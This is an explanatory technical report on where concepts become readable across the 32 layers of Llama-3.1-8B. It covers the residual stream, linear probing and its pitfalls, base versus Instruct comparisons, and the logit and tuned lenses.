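# Where concepts form across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and what deleting layers does to the model

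## The layers of Llama-3.1-8B and the residual stream

Llama-3.1-8B is a language model with about eight billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Meta released it on July 23, 2024, after training it on roughly 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of publicly available text, according to Meta's model card, *Llama 3.1 8B*. The model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To do this, it passes each token through 32 layers that have the same design but different parameters.

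Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download those weights. At two bytes per parameter they take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a single good graphics card, so a small research group can experiment on individual layers. Some researchers look for the layer at which a property of the text, such as its sentiment or topic, becomes readable from the model's internal numbers. Others skip layers and measure what the model can no longer do. Because of the way the layers connect, a concept can become readable at a layer that didn't produce it, and it may survive when that layer is deleted.

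### What a layer contains

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta's Llama Team, 2024) describes a standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, with few changes from Llama 2. The 8B version has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, which means it has a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token, and each layer updates that vector.

Every layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens. Its 32 heads work in parallel, each comparing the current token with itself and all earlier tokens, then bringing in a weighted mix of the information they hold. The heads can't use later tokens, because the model has to predict them. To save memory, the heads share eight sets of keys and values (the vectors a head compares against and copies from), with four heads to a set. The heads also account for word order, because the model rotates the vectors they compare by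 an angle that depends on each token's position.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer works on each token separately. It expands the 4,096 numbers to 14,336, applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to 4,096:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big)$$

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves negative ones towards zero, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number.

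Llama-3.1-8B has a large matrix at each end of its stack of layers. The input matrix holds a row of 4,096 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The Llama Team gives the vocabulary size as 128,000 tokens, but the released model has 128,256 rows because it adds special tokens, such as one that marks the start of a text. The output matrix turns the final vector into one score per token. Some models use a single matrix for both jobs, but Llama-3.1-8B has two, so the direction that represents a token at the input need not resemble the direction that makes the model predict that token at the output.

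With these sizes, each layer has about 218 million parameters, or 2.7% of the model. Four fifths of a layer's parameters are in the MLP. The two vocabulary matrices together hold about another billion.

### One token's path

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the computation of a layer in four lines. Let $h_l$ be the input to layer $l$, one vector per token:

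$$a_l = \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$
$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$
$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_l))$$
$$h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

For the token "bank", the model looks up the token's row in the input matrix, which is $h_0$. Layer 0 makes a normalised copy of $h_0$ by dividing it by its root-mean-square and multiplying each of its 4,096 numbers by a learned weight. Attention works on this copy, and the model adds the result, $a_0$, to the unnormalised $h_0$. The layer then makes a normalised copy of this sum, runs the MLP on the copy, and adds the MLP's output to the sum. The result is $h_1$, the input to layer 1.

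No layer ever replaces the vector; each one only adds to it. Substituting the equations into one another all the way up gives

$$h_{32} = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{31} (a_l + m_l)$$

so the final state is a sum of 65 vectors: the embedding (the row from the input matrix) and the outputs of 64 sublayers. The model normalises this sum, multiplies it by the output matrix and converts the scores to probabilities. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the running sum the residual stream, and pictured it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. They worked on toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, but the additive structure is the same in Llama.

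Each term in the sum after the embedding depends on the terms before it. The MLP in layer 20 computes its output $m_{20}$ from the total of 42 earlier vectors: the embedding, both outputs of layers 0 to 19, and the attention output of layer 20. Changing any one of them changes $m_{20}$ and everything after it. A researcher can record the 65 vectors in one run and check that they add up, but cannot find out what the model would have computed without $a_5$ by subtracting it, because the later vectors would have changed too. Deleting a layer, which means passing $h_l$ on unchanged as $h_{l+1}$, removes two terms from the sum and alters all the later ones.

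Elhage and colleagues point out that the information a layer adds to the stream stays there until a later layer removes it, for instance by adding its negative. They saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. Removing information would make sense in Llama-3.1-8B, because its roughly 459,000 MLP neurons all communicate through only 4,096 dimensions.

The residual stream tends to grow because each sublayer adds its output to it. Each sublayer's input is normalised, so before training the outputs are all about the same size in expectation, and an addition of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. Csordás and colleagues note that training could offset this by giving later layers larger weights, but the usual penalty on large weights discourages it. When they measured the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, the stream grew rapidly and the sublayer outputs grew more slowly. A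 late layer therefore needs a larger output than an early one to change the stream's direction by the same amount.

### Counting the layers

In these equations and below, the layers are numbered from 0 to 31. "At layer 12" could still mean either the stream going into the layer ($h_{12}$) or the stream coming out of it ($h_{13}$).

Some researchers number the layers 1 to 32 instead of 0 to 31, which shifts every layer number by one. The shift is harder to notice in activations taken from the software library Transformers, which many researchers use. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the library returns the output of the embedding step plus the output of every layer, which makes 33 entries for Llama-3.1-8B. Entry 0 is the embedding, before any layer has run. Entry 16 is the output of layer 15 and the input to layer 16, so a plot that labels it "layer 16" may mean either.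 Neuronpedia, a site for browsing features inside the model, has a set named "11-resid-post" on its page *Llama3.1-8B-IT (Instruct)*. The name refers to the residual stream after layer 11, but it doesn't show whether the count starts at 0 or 1.

An off-by-one error in the layer number is harmless when the finding is "somewhere in the middle", but it points to the wrong layer when one layer is critical and its neighbours aren't.

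### Base and Instruct

Meta released two versions of the model. The base model, Llama-3.1-8B, is trained only to continue text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct starts from the base model's weights and is trained further to answer requests. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes six rounds of this further training. Each round consists of supervised fine-tuning on example responses, followed by direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses ranked by annotators and makes the preferred one more probable. These details are for the 405B model. The Llama Team says it used similar methods to pre-train the smaller models but doesn't say the same about later training, so the exact recipe for the 8B is less certain. The further training changes the weights but not the architecture, so both versions have 32 layers of the same sizes.

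The base and Instruct models also take different prompts. According to *Llama 3.1*, Meta's guide to prompt formats, the base model takes a start marker followed by plain text. The Instruct model takes a chat template: a header for the system message, default text with dates and a line describing the model as a helpful assistant, an end-of-turn marker, a header for the user's message, the message itself, another end-of-turn marker, and a header for the assistant's reply. This difference affects layer measurements because researchers often read the stream at the last token of the prompt. In the base model that token is usually the end of the text under study, whereas in the Instruct model it belongs to the template and is the same for every prompt. Any information about the text at that template token has been carried there by attention from earlier tokens.

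Giving the base model the chat template too would not make the comparison fair. PyTorch's documentation for Llama 3, the release just before 3.1, warns that the base model's extra special tokens are untrained, so the template would feed it vectors that have no learned meaning.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence on how far results carry over between the base and Instruct models. The team used activation patching on pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They ran the model on the false statement, replaced the vector at one token and one layer with the vector from the true statement, and measured how far the model's answer shifted from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Repeating this for every token and layer gives a map of where a swap changes the answer. Across seven datasets, the maps for base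 and Instruct correlated at between 0.98 and 0.998.

Those correlations somewhat overstate the match. Before computing them, Du and colleagues divided each map into 20 levels and set the lower ten to zero, so the correlations mostly show that the strong spots coincide. On two of the datasets, a single spot still differed by half the full scale. But the broad result looks solid. Du and colleagues also patched vectors between the models. Vectors from the base model almost always worked in Instruct, while vectors from Instruct often failed in the base model. Post-training seems to keep the old representations of facts and add new ones.

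The same holds for truth and falsehood in general. A classifier that Du and colleagues trained on the base model's activations sorted true from false statements in Instruct's activations about as well as one trained on Instruct, within four percentage points on all six test sets. But the direction in the residual stream that separates harmful from harmless requests changes with post-training, and the base model's version of it has little effect on Instruct's refusals to harmful requests. A finding about the base model is thus a decent guide to Instruct when it concerns factual statements, but a poor one when it concerns a behaviour that post-training was meant to create, such as refusal.

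The base model and Instruct score similarly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam over many subjects, but two models with such close scores can still handle a harmful request quite differently. Meta reports 66.7% for the base model and 69.4% for Instruct, each with five worked examples in the prompt.

### Present, used, computed here

In this line of research, a concept is any property of the text that an experimenter can label, such as positive or negative sentiment, truth or falsehood, or the sense in which a word is used. A concept emerges at the first layer where it is readable during a single pass through the model. "Readable" means that some method can detect the concept, most often a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on one layer's activations. Elsewhere in AI, "emergence" usually refers to abilities that appear as models get bigger or train longer.

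The word "bank" has different senses in "The river rose, so we left the bank" and "The loan closed, so we left the bank". At $h_0$ its vector is identical in both, because the input matrix has one row for the token regardless of context, so no probe could tell the senses apart. Attention can then bring in information from "river" or "loan". (If the clue came after "bank", the stream at "bank" could never contain it.) A probe at this token might, for example, fail up to the input of layer 5 and succeed on that layer's output.

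That shows that the information is present in the stream after layer 5, but not that the model uses it there. Testing for use requires an intervention, such as swapping the vector at "bank" between the two sentences and checking whether the model now predicts words about money after the river sentence. If nothing changes, the model may be using "river" directly, and the sense that can be read at "bank" may be a by-product.

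In Du and colleagues' experiments on the base model, high classification accuracy didn't predict a strong effect on the model's answers. They classified statements along a truth direction, and also added that direction to the residual stream to flip the model's answers. Of the six datasets, statements about classes of animals had the highest classification accuracy, 97.2%, but the second-weakest flipping effect, 0.72 on a scale where 1 is a complete flip. Statements about cities had an accuracy of only 81.1% but the strongest effect, 0.83. This mismatch may be partly due to the classifier, which had to generalize from the other five datasets.

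The model can also stop using information that remains in the residual stream. Csordás and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a simple arithmetic question and replaced the residual stream vector with an uninformative average, one token and one layer at a time. This disturbed the answer up to about the middle of the model but had minimal effect after that. The architecture doesn't erase a token's vector at the halfway point, so a probe might well still read the number from it for another dozen layers.

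The claim that the *computation happens here* is even harder to establish. In the invented example, layer 5 may have worked out the sense of "bank". Or layers 1 to 4 may each have contributed a little, and layer 5 added enough for the probe to succeed. Or an earlier layer may have already put the idea of a riverside into the stream at "river", and a head in layer 5 copied it to "bank". The probe gives the same result in all three cases. It will probably give that result at layer 20 too, long after the sense was worked out, because the stream keeps the information it has.

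## Training a probe at every layer

A linear probe multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers in a residual stream vector by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero:

$$w \cdot h_l + b > 0$$

Training finds weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that sort the labelled examples as well as possible. To see where a concept emerges, researchers train a separate probe on the stream after each layer and plot its accuracy against depth. This takes little compute, but the layer where the concept seems to emerge depends on which token the researchers read, how large the probe is, and how they define emergence.

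### From labelled texts to a curve

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) probed the base version of Llama-3-8B for the concepts of ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. Llama-3-8B is the release before Llama-3.1-8B and has the same number of layers (32) and the same width (4,096).

The texts should differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. The team collected 30,000 short passages from Project Gutenberg and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write pairs of passages that copied their sentence structure. One passage in each pair contained the concept and the other didn't. One pair for ambition was "I aim to reach a million followers this year" and "I need the followers to see this". GPT-4o then labelled every passage again under a separate prompt, and the team kept only the pairs with opposite labels. On passages that people had labelled by hand, its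 labels were correct 92% to 98% of the time. The team also removed pairs that named the concept outright, for instance with a word built on "ambit" or "aspir". This left between 8,296 passages (investigation) and 15,350 (envy) per concept.

A passage has many tokens, but the probe needs one vector. Abdelwahab and colleagues tried both the vector at the last token and the average over all tokens. Other researchers use the vector at the word they are studying. *Where meaning lives* (2026), which probes several kinds of language model for properties of words such as their frequency, found that this choice affects both what a probe can recover and which layer works best. The final layer was rarely the best one.

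The team trained its probes on 70% of the passages, used 10% to decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining 20%. These are the test accuracies of the last-token probes at three depths, in per cent. (The team counts the embedding as layer 0, so its layers 1, 15 and 32 are layers 0, 14 and 31 here.)

| Concept | After layer 0 | After layer 14 | After layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 81 | 91 | 92 |
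| Investigation | 83 | 90 | 92 |
| Democracy | 79 | 96 | 95 |
| Envy | 84 | 95 | 94 |

Before layer 0, accuracy is close to 50%, no better than guessing, because the last token's vector is only a row of the input matrix, often the row for a full stop.

### Reading a layer off the curve

The same accuracy curve can place the emergence of ambition in Llama-3-8B at the first layer, the last layer or somewhere between, depending on the rule used. One rule picks the first layer where accuracy passes a fixed threshold. A threshold of 70% gives layer 0, while 90% gives a layer somewhere between 1 and 14. Another rule picks the steepest rise, which is also at layer 0, because accuracy jumps by about 30 points there and can rise only 19 more. A third rule picks the layer with the highest accuracy, which among the three layers in the table is the model's last.

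The peak is a poor guide on a curve this flat. Layers 14 and 31 differ by only one point, and when all 32 layers score nearly the same, which one scores highest depends partly on noise.

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, used a 70% threshold and two more rules. This early study covered Llama 2 (7B and 13B) and several sizes of Gemma and Qwen, which are model families from Google and Alibaba. It didn't probe any Llama 3 model. Writing $\alpha_i$ for the accuracy at layer $i$, the team looked at the ratio between neighbouring layers:

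$$\beta_i = \alpha_i / \alpha_{i-1}$$

Their "jumping point" is the first layer where $\beta_i$ is at least 1.1. By this definition, a concept whose accuracy rises three points per layer for ten layers has no jumping point. Their "converging point" is supposed to mark where the accuracy curve levels off, but the printed formula takes the last layer at which accuracy changes by less than 3%, which is the final layer on any curve that ends flat. The team reports converging points in early layers, so it presumably used a different formula.

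A fixed threshold also mixes up depth and difficulty. Suppose two concepts start at 50% and rise over the same layers, one to a ceiling of 95% and the other to 75%. The first passes 70% when it is 44% of the way to its ceiling, and the second when it is 80% of the way, so the harder concept looks deeper even though the timing is the same. Measuring each curve against its own ceiling would avoid this.

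In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) argue for using the layer with the steepest rise. They reason that high accuracy at a layer may only mean that the stream still holds information from many layers earlier, whereas a steep rise suggests that the model is building the concept there. They average the probe's score, $w \cdot h_l$, over texts that contain the concept. The "belief point" is the layer where this average rises most in one step, provided that the probe's accuracy there is also near its best. In Gemma-2-2B, probes can detect toxic language from the early layers on, but its belief point is layer 22 out of 26.

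The argument about retained information is right, but the score is also an imperfect measure of construction. The residual stream grows with depth, so a score that multiplies it by a fixed-length direction can rise steeply at a late layer even if the concept is no easier to distinguish. The average also leaves out texts without the concept, whose scores may have risen just as much. Finally, every curve has a steepest rise, so finding one doesn't show that a concept forms there. In Llama-3.2-1B, for example, the belief point for truthfulness is layer 1, where the probe was right 55.2% of the time.

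### More weights than examples

Some probing studies use very few texts. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Bouwens ran 215 prompts in 16 task categories through four instruction-tuned models.

With 215 prompts and 4,096 dimensions, accuracy on the training set means nothing. Give each prompt a label $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$. A probe that reproduces all the labels exactly has to satisfy 215 equations:

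$$w \cdot h^{(i)} + b = y_i, \qquad i = 1, \dots, 215$$

The probe has 4,097 unknowns, the 4,096 weights and the constant, with which to fit 215 labels. If the 215 vectors are linearly independent, as vectors from different texts generally are, every possible set of labels has infinitely many solutions, because 3,882 dimensions are left over. The probe would score 100% on these vectors even if a researcher assigned the labels by flipping a coin.

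A probe can fit random labels perfectly even when it is trained on thousands of examples. With 4,097 unknowns, 8,194 examples labeled by coin flip have a 50% chance of being perfectly separable. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained their probes for investigation on only about 5,800 passages.

Researchers therefore test on texts that the probe hasn't seen. A probe that has memorised coin-flip labels gets about half of the new ones right, so a held-out accuracy of 90% shows that the vectors and labels are connected. The test set also has to be big enough. The one for ambition has about 2,370 passages, so the random choice of passages moves the accuracy by around half a point. Setting aside a fifth of 215 prompts for testing gives only 43, or fewer than three per category, so one prompt could change a category's score by more than 30 points.

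Bouwens sorts categories only into early, middle and late, which such data can support. The exact ranking changed with the way the activations were scaled. By default the study used z-scores, which put all dimensions on a common scale. The ranking from unscaled activations had a correlation of 0.287 with the default ranking, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. For vectors scaled to equal length, the correlation was 0.101. Broadly, spatial navigation and logical reasoning became decodable earlier than some other categories. The study is weak evidence about Llama-3.1-8B, because the abstract calls the Llama model "Llama-8B" without giving a version, and the result specific to that model is that confidence was more concentrated than in the other models.

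Another safeguard is to shrink the probe. Abdelwahab and colleagues compressed each vector to the directions in which ordinary passages vary most, and trained probes on only 20, 40 or 80 numbers. They found it reassuring that 80 numbers were enough for good accuracy. But shrinking the probe also changes how accuracy varies across layers. For democracy, the full probe scores 79% after layer 0, 96% after layer 14 and 95% after layer 31, while the 80-number probe scores 88%, 80% and 92%. Of these three layers, layer 14 gives the full probe its highest score and the small probe its lowest, apparently because much of the relevant information there lies outside the 80 main directions. After layer 0, the full probe does worse than the small one, perhaps because its extra weights fit noise.

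### Labels that mean nothing

A probe can also pass a held-out test by learning something simpler than the concept. If "walked" appears in both the training and test texts, a probe for past tense can succeed by memorizing which words are past tense.

Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, measure how well a probe can memorise a label for each word. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) used them on 25 models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each word had one arbitrary label wherever it occurred, so a probe could label words in new sentences correctly only by recognising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control may have done little more than memorise which label goes with each word.

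Abdelwahab and colleagues used a weaker version. They shuffled the labels of the training passages, trained new probes and tested them against the true labels. Accuracy fell to about 50% at every layer, and they concluded that the probes don't learn the concepts by themselves. But that fall was almost guaranteed, because a probe can't learn the true labels from shuffled ones, however much it can memorise. The test would detect little besides a mistake that leaks the answers into the evaluation. The team concedes elsewhere that some of the accuracy may still come from the probe.

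### What the words alone give away

The most informative control in the Llama-3-8B study is the average of the vectors at the embedding. These vectors contain no context, so their average summarizes which words occur in the passage, regardless of order. A probe on this average detected ambition with 87% accuracy.

So the vocabulary reveals most of the answer, even after the team removed the obvious words. The last-token probe's 81% accuracy after layer 0 is worse than using the words alone, and its 92% at the end is only five points better. Much of the climb from 50% may only show how quickly attention carries word information to the end of the passage. If "emerging" means beating the words alone, the last-token probe reaches that point somewhere between layers 1 and 14, not at layer 0.

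To test whether the model does more than count words, Abdelwahab and colleagues wrote 50 stories for each concept. Each story has 32 sentences, and the concept is present in just two of them. The outputs of probes on the latest token rose in those two sentences and fell afterwards, while probes on the running average of the whole story missed the change. The team takes this as evidence that the model does more than count words. It's decent evidence, but the whole-story average is a weak baseline because 30 irrelevant sentences dilute it. An average over the current sentence would have been a stronger one.

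Li and Subramani trained probes to predict a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. In the models they tested, linear probes predicted the dictionary form with 80% to 100% accuracy in the first layers and became steadily less accurate in later layers. Accuracy for inflection stayed at 90% to 100% in all layers.

The model can retain information about the word even as the linear probe's accuracy falls. When Li and Subramani replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, accuracy fell less, so some of the information was still there in a form that a linear probe can't read. Similarly, a rising curve may show that information already present is changing into a form that a linear probe can read more easily.

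### Which concepts come first

In many descriptions of language models, simple properties form in early layers and abstract ones form later. Some of the probing evidence fits this. *Where meaning lives* reports that word-level properties come before properties of meaning in the models it covers. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, found a neat progression of this kind in the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B.

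Bogdan first trained classifiers on short texts such as "An apple" to predict features that people had listed for each object, such as whether it is edible. The next texts named two things, such as a church and an organ, and the classifiers predicted whether people consider them related. The last set contained four-part analogies, some of them scrambled. For example, "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken" is valid, but swapping the egg and the chicken makes it invalid. The layers where the classifiers performed best were deeper for each successive set.

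Other studies give different orders. In the table, the layer numbers for Abdelwahab and colleagues use this report's numbering, and the others are as published.

| Study | Model | Rule | Order, earliest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen | Threshold and plateau | City facts and sentiment, then questions that need reasoning |
| Bogdan | Llama-3.2-3B | Peak | Single objects (2–7), relations (8–12), analogies (10–15) |
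| Palit and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Steepest rise | Truthfulness (14), reasoning (15), sentiment (21), toxicity (22) |
| Palit and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | Steepest rise | Truthfulness (1), reasoning (9), toxicity (14), sentiment (15) |
| Abdelwahab and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Best tracking in stories | Democracy (6), envy (9), ambition (12), investigation (30) |
| Abdelwahab and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Best tracking in stories | Investigation (5), ambition (11), envy (13), democracy (15) |

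Jin and colleagues find that reasoning forms in later layers than sentiment. Palit and colleagues find the reverse, and Bouwens also places logical reasoning early. The results conflict partly because the studies use "reasoning" to mean different things. Jin and colleagues' probes had to predict the answers to questions that the model has to work out in several steps. Palit and colleagues' probes only had to tell multi-step questions from single-step ones. The wording of a question can reveal which kind it is. The team found an internal feature that responds to phrases like "formal or casual", and it appeared in the analysis of 71 reasoning prompts and no simple-recall prompts. Bouwens's probes had to recognise the type of task. Recognising a reasoning question is surely easier than answering it, so it may well happen in earlier layers.

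The difference in the sentiment results is harder to explain. Both teams used short movie reviews labeled positive or negative. Jin and colleagues saw accuracy level off in the intermediate layers. Palit and colleagues had picked sentiment as an example of an early concept, but found that its score rose most steeply at layer 21 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B. The teams used different models and prompts, but they also used different rules for deciding where a concept forms, and accuracy can plateau long before the score makes its largest jump.

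Jin and colleagues' general claim that harder concepts need deeper layers is weaker than it looks. To rank their datasets by difficulty, they asked three models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to answer the questions directly. The models got 65% on a set of common-knowledge claims and 66% on sarcastic headlines, so by this measure both were harder than the multi-step questions, on which the models got 70%. Yet the probes did well on the claims and headlines in the shallow or middle layers, and the team classed both datasets as easy. One of the two reasoning datasets also has only 500 examples, so its probes in Llama-2-7B had ten times as many weights as training texts.

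The order of the stories' four concepts across the layers depends on the model. Investigation comes last in Llama-3-8B and first in Gemma-2-2B. The team chose these layers by comparing plots of the probes' outputs, so a difference of two or three layers probably isn't meaningful, but a difference of 25 is hard to dismiss. These results don't support the idea that "abstract concepts" have a fixed layer.

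Bogdan found a more complicated progression in the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. The readability of relations and analogies peaked at layers 12 to 16, fell, and then peaked again at layers 25 to 33. The two peaks were clearest in what the attention and MLP sublayers added to the residual stream. Bogdan speculates that the model may first build up the meaning of a phrase and later revise it using the wider context. He attributes the double peak to scale, because the 3B model showed only one peak. He may be right, but instruction tuning could also be the cause, because Llama 3.3 exists only in an instruction-tuned version.

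Llama-3.1-8B is between these two models in size, and we can't tell from either result whether it has one peak or two. Converting layer numbers into percentages doesn't help much, because relations peak 29% to 43% of the way through the 3B model, but the first peak in the 70B model comes at 15% to 20%.

Even within one model, the layer where a relation emerges depends on which token is probed. Bogdan added about 100 words of filler after each text and read the vector at the last word of the filler. The classifiers could still recover properties of the text's opening words, but the best layers were consistently deeper. Filler placed before the text made almost no difference, although Jin and colleagues found that in Gemma-2B even a meaningless "aaa" or "bbb" in front of the text delayed the rise in accuracy. Any report of the layer where a relation emerges should therefore include the token.

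### From the base model to Instruct

The truth classifier that Du and colleagues carried over from the base model to Instruct used a simple truth direction, the difference between the average vector of true statements and the average vector of false statements. This direction was very similar across the base model, Instruct, and a third model that other researchers had made from the same base by supervised fine-tuning alone.

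Refusal directions transfer poorly from the base model to Instruct, but a direction taken from Instruct is effective in the base model. Someone who wants to detect refusal in Instruct should train the probe on Instruct.

Du and colleagues compared truth directions only at the layer where swapping activations had the most effect, so their result doesn't show that the whole accuracy curve stays the same after post-training. Li and Subramani compared whole curves and found the same pattern in base and instruction-tuned models, including the two versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Word identity became harder to read over the layers, while inflection was readable at all of them. Any model needs both properties to predict the next word, so there is little reason to expect post-training to change the layers where they can be read.

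## Reading intermediate layers as words and as sparse features

A probe can only find a concept that researchers have labelled. With two other methods, they can read a layer without choosing a concept first. The logit lens turns a residual stream vector into a ranking of possible next tokens. A sparse autoencoder splits the vector into features, many of which match a recognisable topic or type of word.

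### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It takes the two steps that normally follow the last layer, the final normalisation and the output matrix $W_U$, and applies them to an earlier vector:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}_f(h_l)$$

The result is one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. At $h_{32}$ these are the model's real scores. For earlier layers, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, spell out what the lens ignores. For Llama-3.1-8B, the real scores are

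$$W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}_f\Big(h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{31}(a_k + m_k)\Big)$$

and the logit lens sets the sum to zero. Applied to $h_{20}$, it gives exactly the output that the model would produce if someone deleted layers 20 to 31.

The normalisation has to stay in because the output matrix was trained on normalised vectors, as *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) points out. Early residual stream vectors are also short, so without division by their root-mean-square, all their scores would be close to zero and every token would get nearly the same probability, whatever the vector contained.

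Wang (2025) released *LogitLens4LLMs*, a toolkit that runs the logit lens on Llama-3.1 and can also read the residual stream between a layer's attention and its MLP. Wang's published example runs the prompt "The capital of France is" through Llama-2-7B.

*MicroLens* (2026) applies the logit lens to two-step questions that ask for the capital of the state containing a given city. For Dallas, a model could first find the state, Texas, and then its capital, Austin. At the city token, the state is among the logit lens's top five words from layer 22 on, taking the median over US cities. At the last token of the prompt, "is", the state appears from layer 25, and the capital appears later.

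Another way of reading vectors as words, which *MicroLens* calls the J-lens, finds the state at "Dallas" from layer 7. The logit lens doesn't show it until layer 22, which makes it look as though the model works out the state there and then passes it to the end of the prompt. Swapping Texas for California at "Dallas" makes the model answer "Sacramento", so the state at that token affects the answer. These layer numbers may not hold for Llama-3.1-8B, and the model doesn't find the state or country before the capital for all cities. Outside the US, the capital showed up in the J-lens no later than the country in 77% of cases, as it would if the model had memorised which capital goes with which city.

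The logit lens misses things like this because it ranks candidates for the next token, and a vector can hold information that has little to do with the next token. After "The river rose, so we left the bank", the next token is probably a full stop. The lens could rank the full stop first at every layer even though the vector at "bank" carries the riverside sense. A concept that no single word expresses, such as whether an analogy is valid, is even harder to spot in a list of tokens. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

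### Correcting the early layers

In early layers the logit lens often returns nonsense. *Density Field State Space Models* (2026) gives an example from Mamba-2, a language model that isn't a transformer. At layer 3, a classifier could tell with 94% accuracy what category of fact a prompt was about, while the logit lens gave "dust" and "undle". At layer 15 the classifier did just as well, but the lens gave only punctuation. By layer 27 the lens gave "located". The vectors therefore contained the category at least 12 layers before the lens showed it.

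Belrose and colleagues give two reasons for this. First, the lens leaves out the sum of what later layers add, which isn't zero on average. Later layers may add much the same thing to every vector, and the output matrix is fitted to vectors that include it, so leaving it out tilts every reading towards the same tokens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average distribution over tokens was 4 to 5 bits away from the model's own at most layers. By comparison, the smallest Pythia model they compared (160 million parameters) and the largest (12 billion) differed by 0.0068 bits. Second, the directions that carry information drift from layer to layer, so a matrix fitted to the last layer misreads the earlier ones.

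Their tuned lens corrects both problems with a learned map for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

The vector $b_l$ stands in for the average of the missing sum, and the matrix $A_l$ maps the layer's directions to those of the last layer. Training adjusts both to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, each $A_l$ would have about 17 million entries, whereas a new output matrix trained for each layer would have 525 million.

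*Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two lenses on a 12-layer model. The table gives the percentage of 204,800 tokens for which each lens ranked the correct next token first.

| After layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 11.7 |
| 6 | 10.8 | 19.0 |
| 9 | 29.5 | 34.9 |
| 11 | 39.0 | 39.0 |

The tuned lens is never more than about eight points ahead, so translation explains only part of the low accuracy in early layers. Most correct predictions become readable only in later layers. The tuned lens ranked the correct token first at some depth in 47% of cases, but the model's final prediction was correct in only 39%, so later layers replaced a correct prediction with a wrong one for about 8% of tokens.

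Because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, it may learn to produce an answer by combining information that the model itself only combines several layers later. Belrose and colleagues found that the directions with the most influence on the lens also tend to have a strong influence on the model's output. This suggests that the model uses those directions, but it doesn't show when the model combines them.

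A lens trained on a base model seems to work on its chat version too. Vicuna 13B is a chat model built from the original LLaMA 13B. On conversations, a lens trained on LLaMA 13B worked about as well on Vicuna as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. The experiment didn't include Llama-3.1.

### When predictions settle

In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) ran the logit lens on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and five other models. For each generated token, Hu recorded the settling layer, the earliest layer from which the lens's top token stays the same through to the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, 33% of tokens settled in the last quarter of the model (layers 24 to 31), the lowest share of the six models. The highest was 85%, in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B.

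The 33% probably doesn't describe ordinary text, because Llama-3.1-8B was repeating itself. Hu used nine prompts and always took the most probable token, and one run of 2,048 tokens contained only 45 different ones. A model that is repeating itself can copy the next token from earlier in the text, which should be easier than working it out. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the same base model after further training on reasoning text, repeated itself less on all nine prompts, and more than half of its tokens settled in the last quarter. The further training could have changed how the model uses its layers, or the less repetitive text could have needed more of them.

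In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) avoided the loops by cutting off Wikipedia passages at random points and having each model predict only the next token. They used the tuned lens on four models, including Llama-3-8B. When the model's prediction was a determiner such as "the", that word first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. For factual questions, one-token answers appeared around layer 20, and the first token of a longer answer appeared around layer 25.

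The early appearance of "the" is partly a coincidence. Frequent tokens dominate the tuned lens's top rank in early layers, whatever the text. In Pythia-6.9B, one of the ten most frequent tokens ranked first more than 75% of the time at the first layer, compared with 33% of the time in the final predictions, and Llama-3-8B showed a similar trend. If the lens ranks "the" first by default, the prediction will seem to form early whenever the final token happens to be "the".

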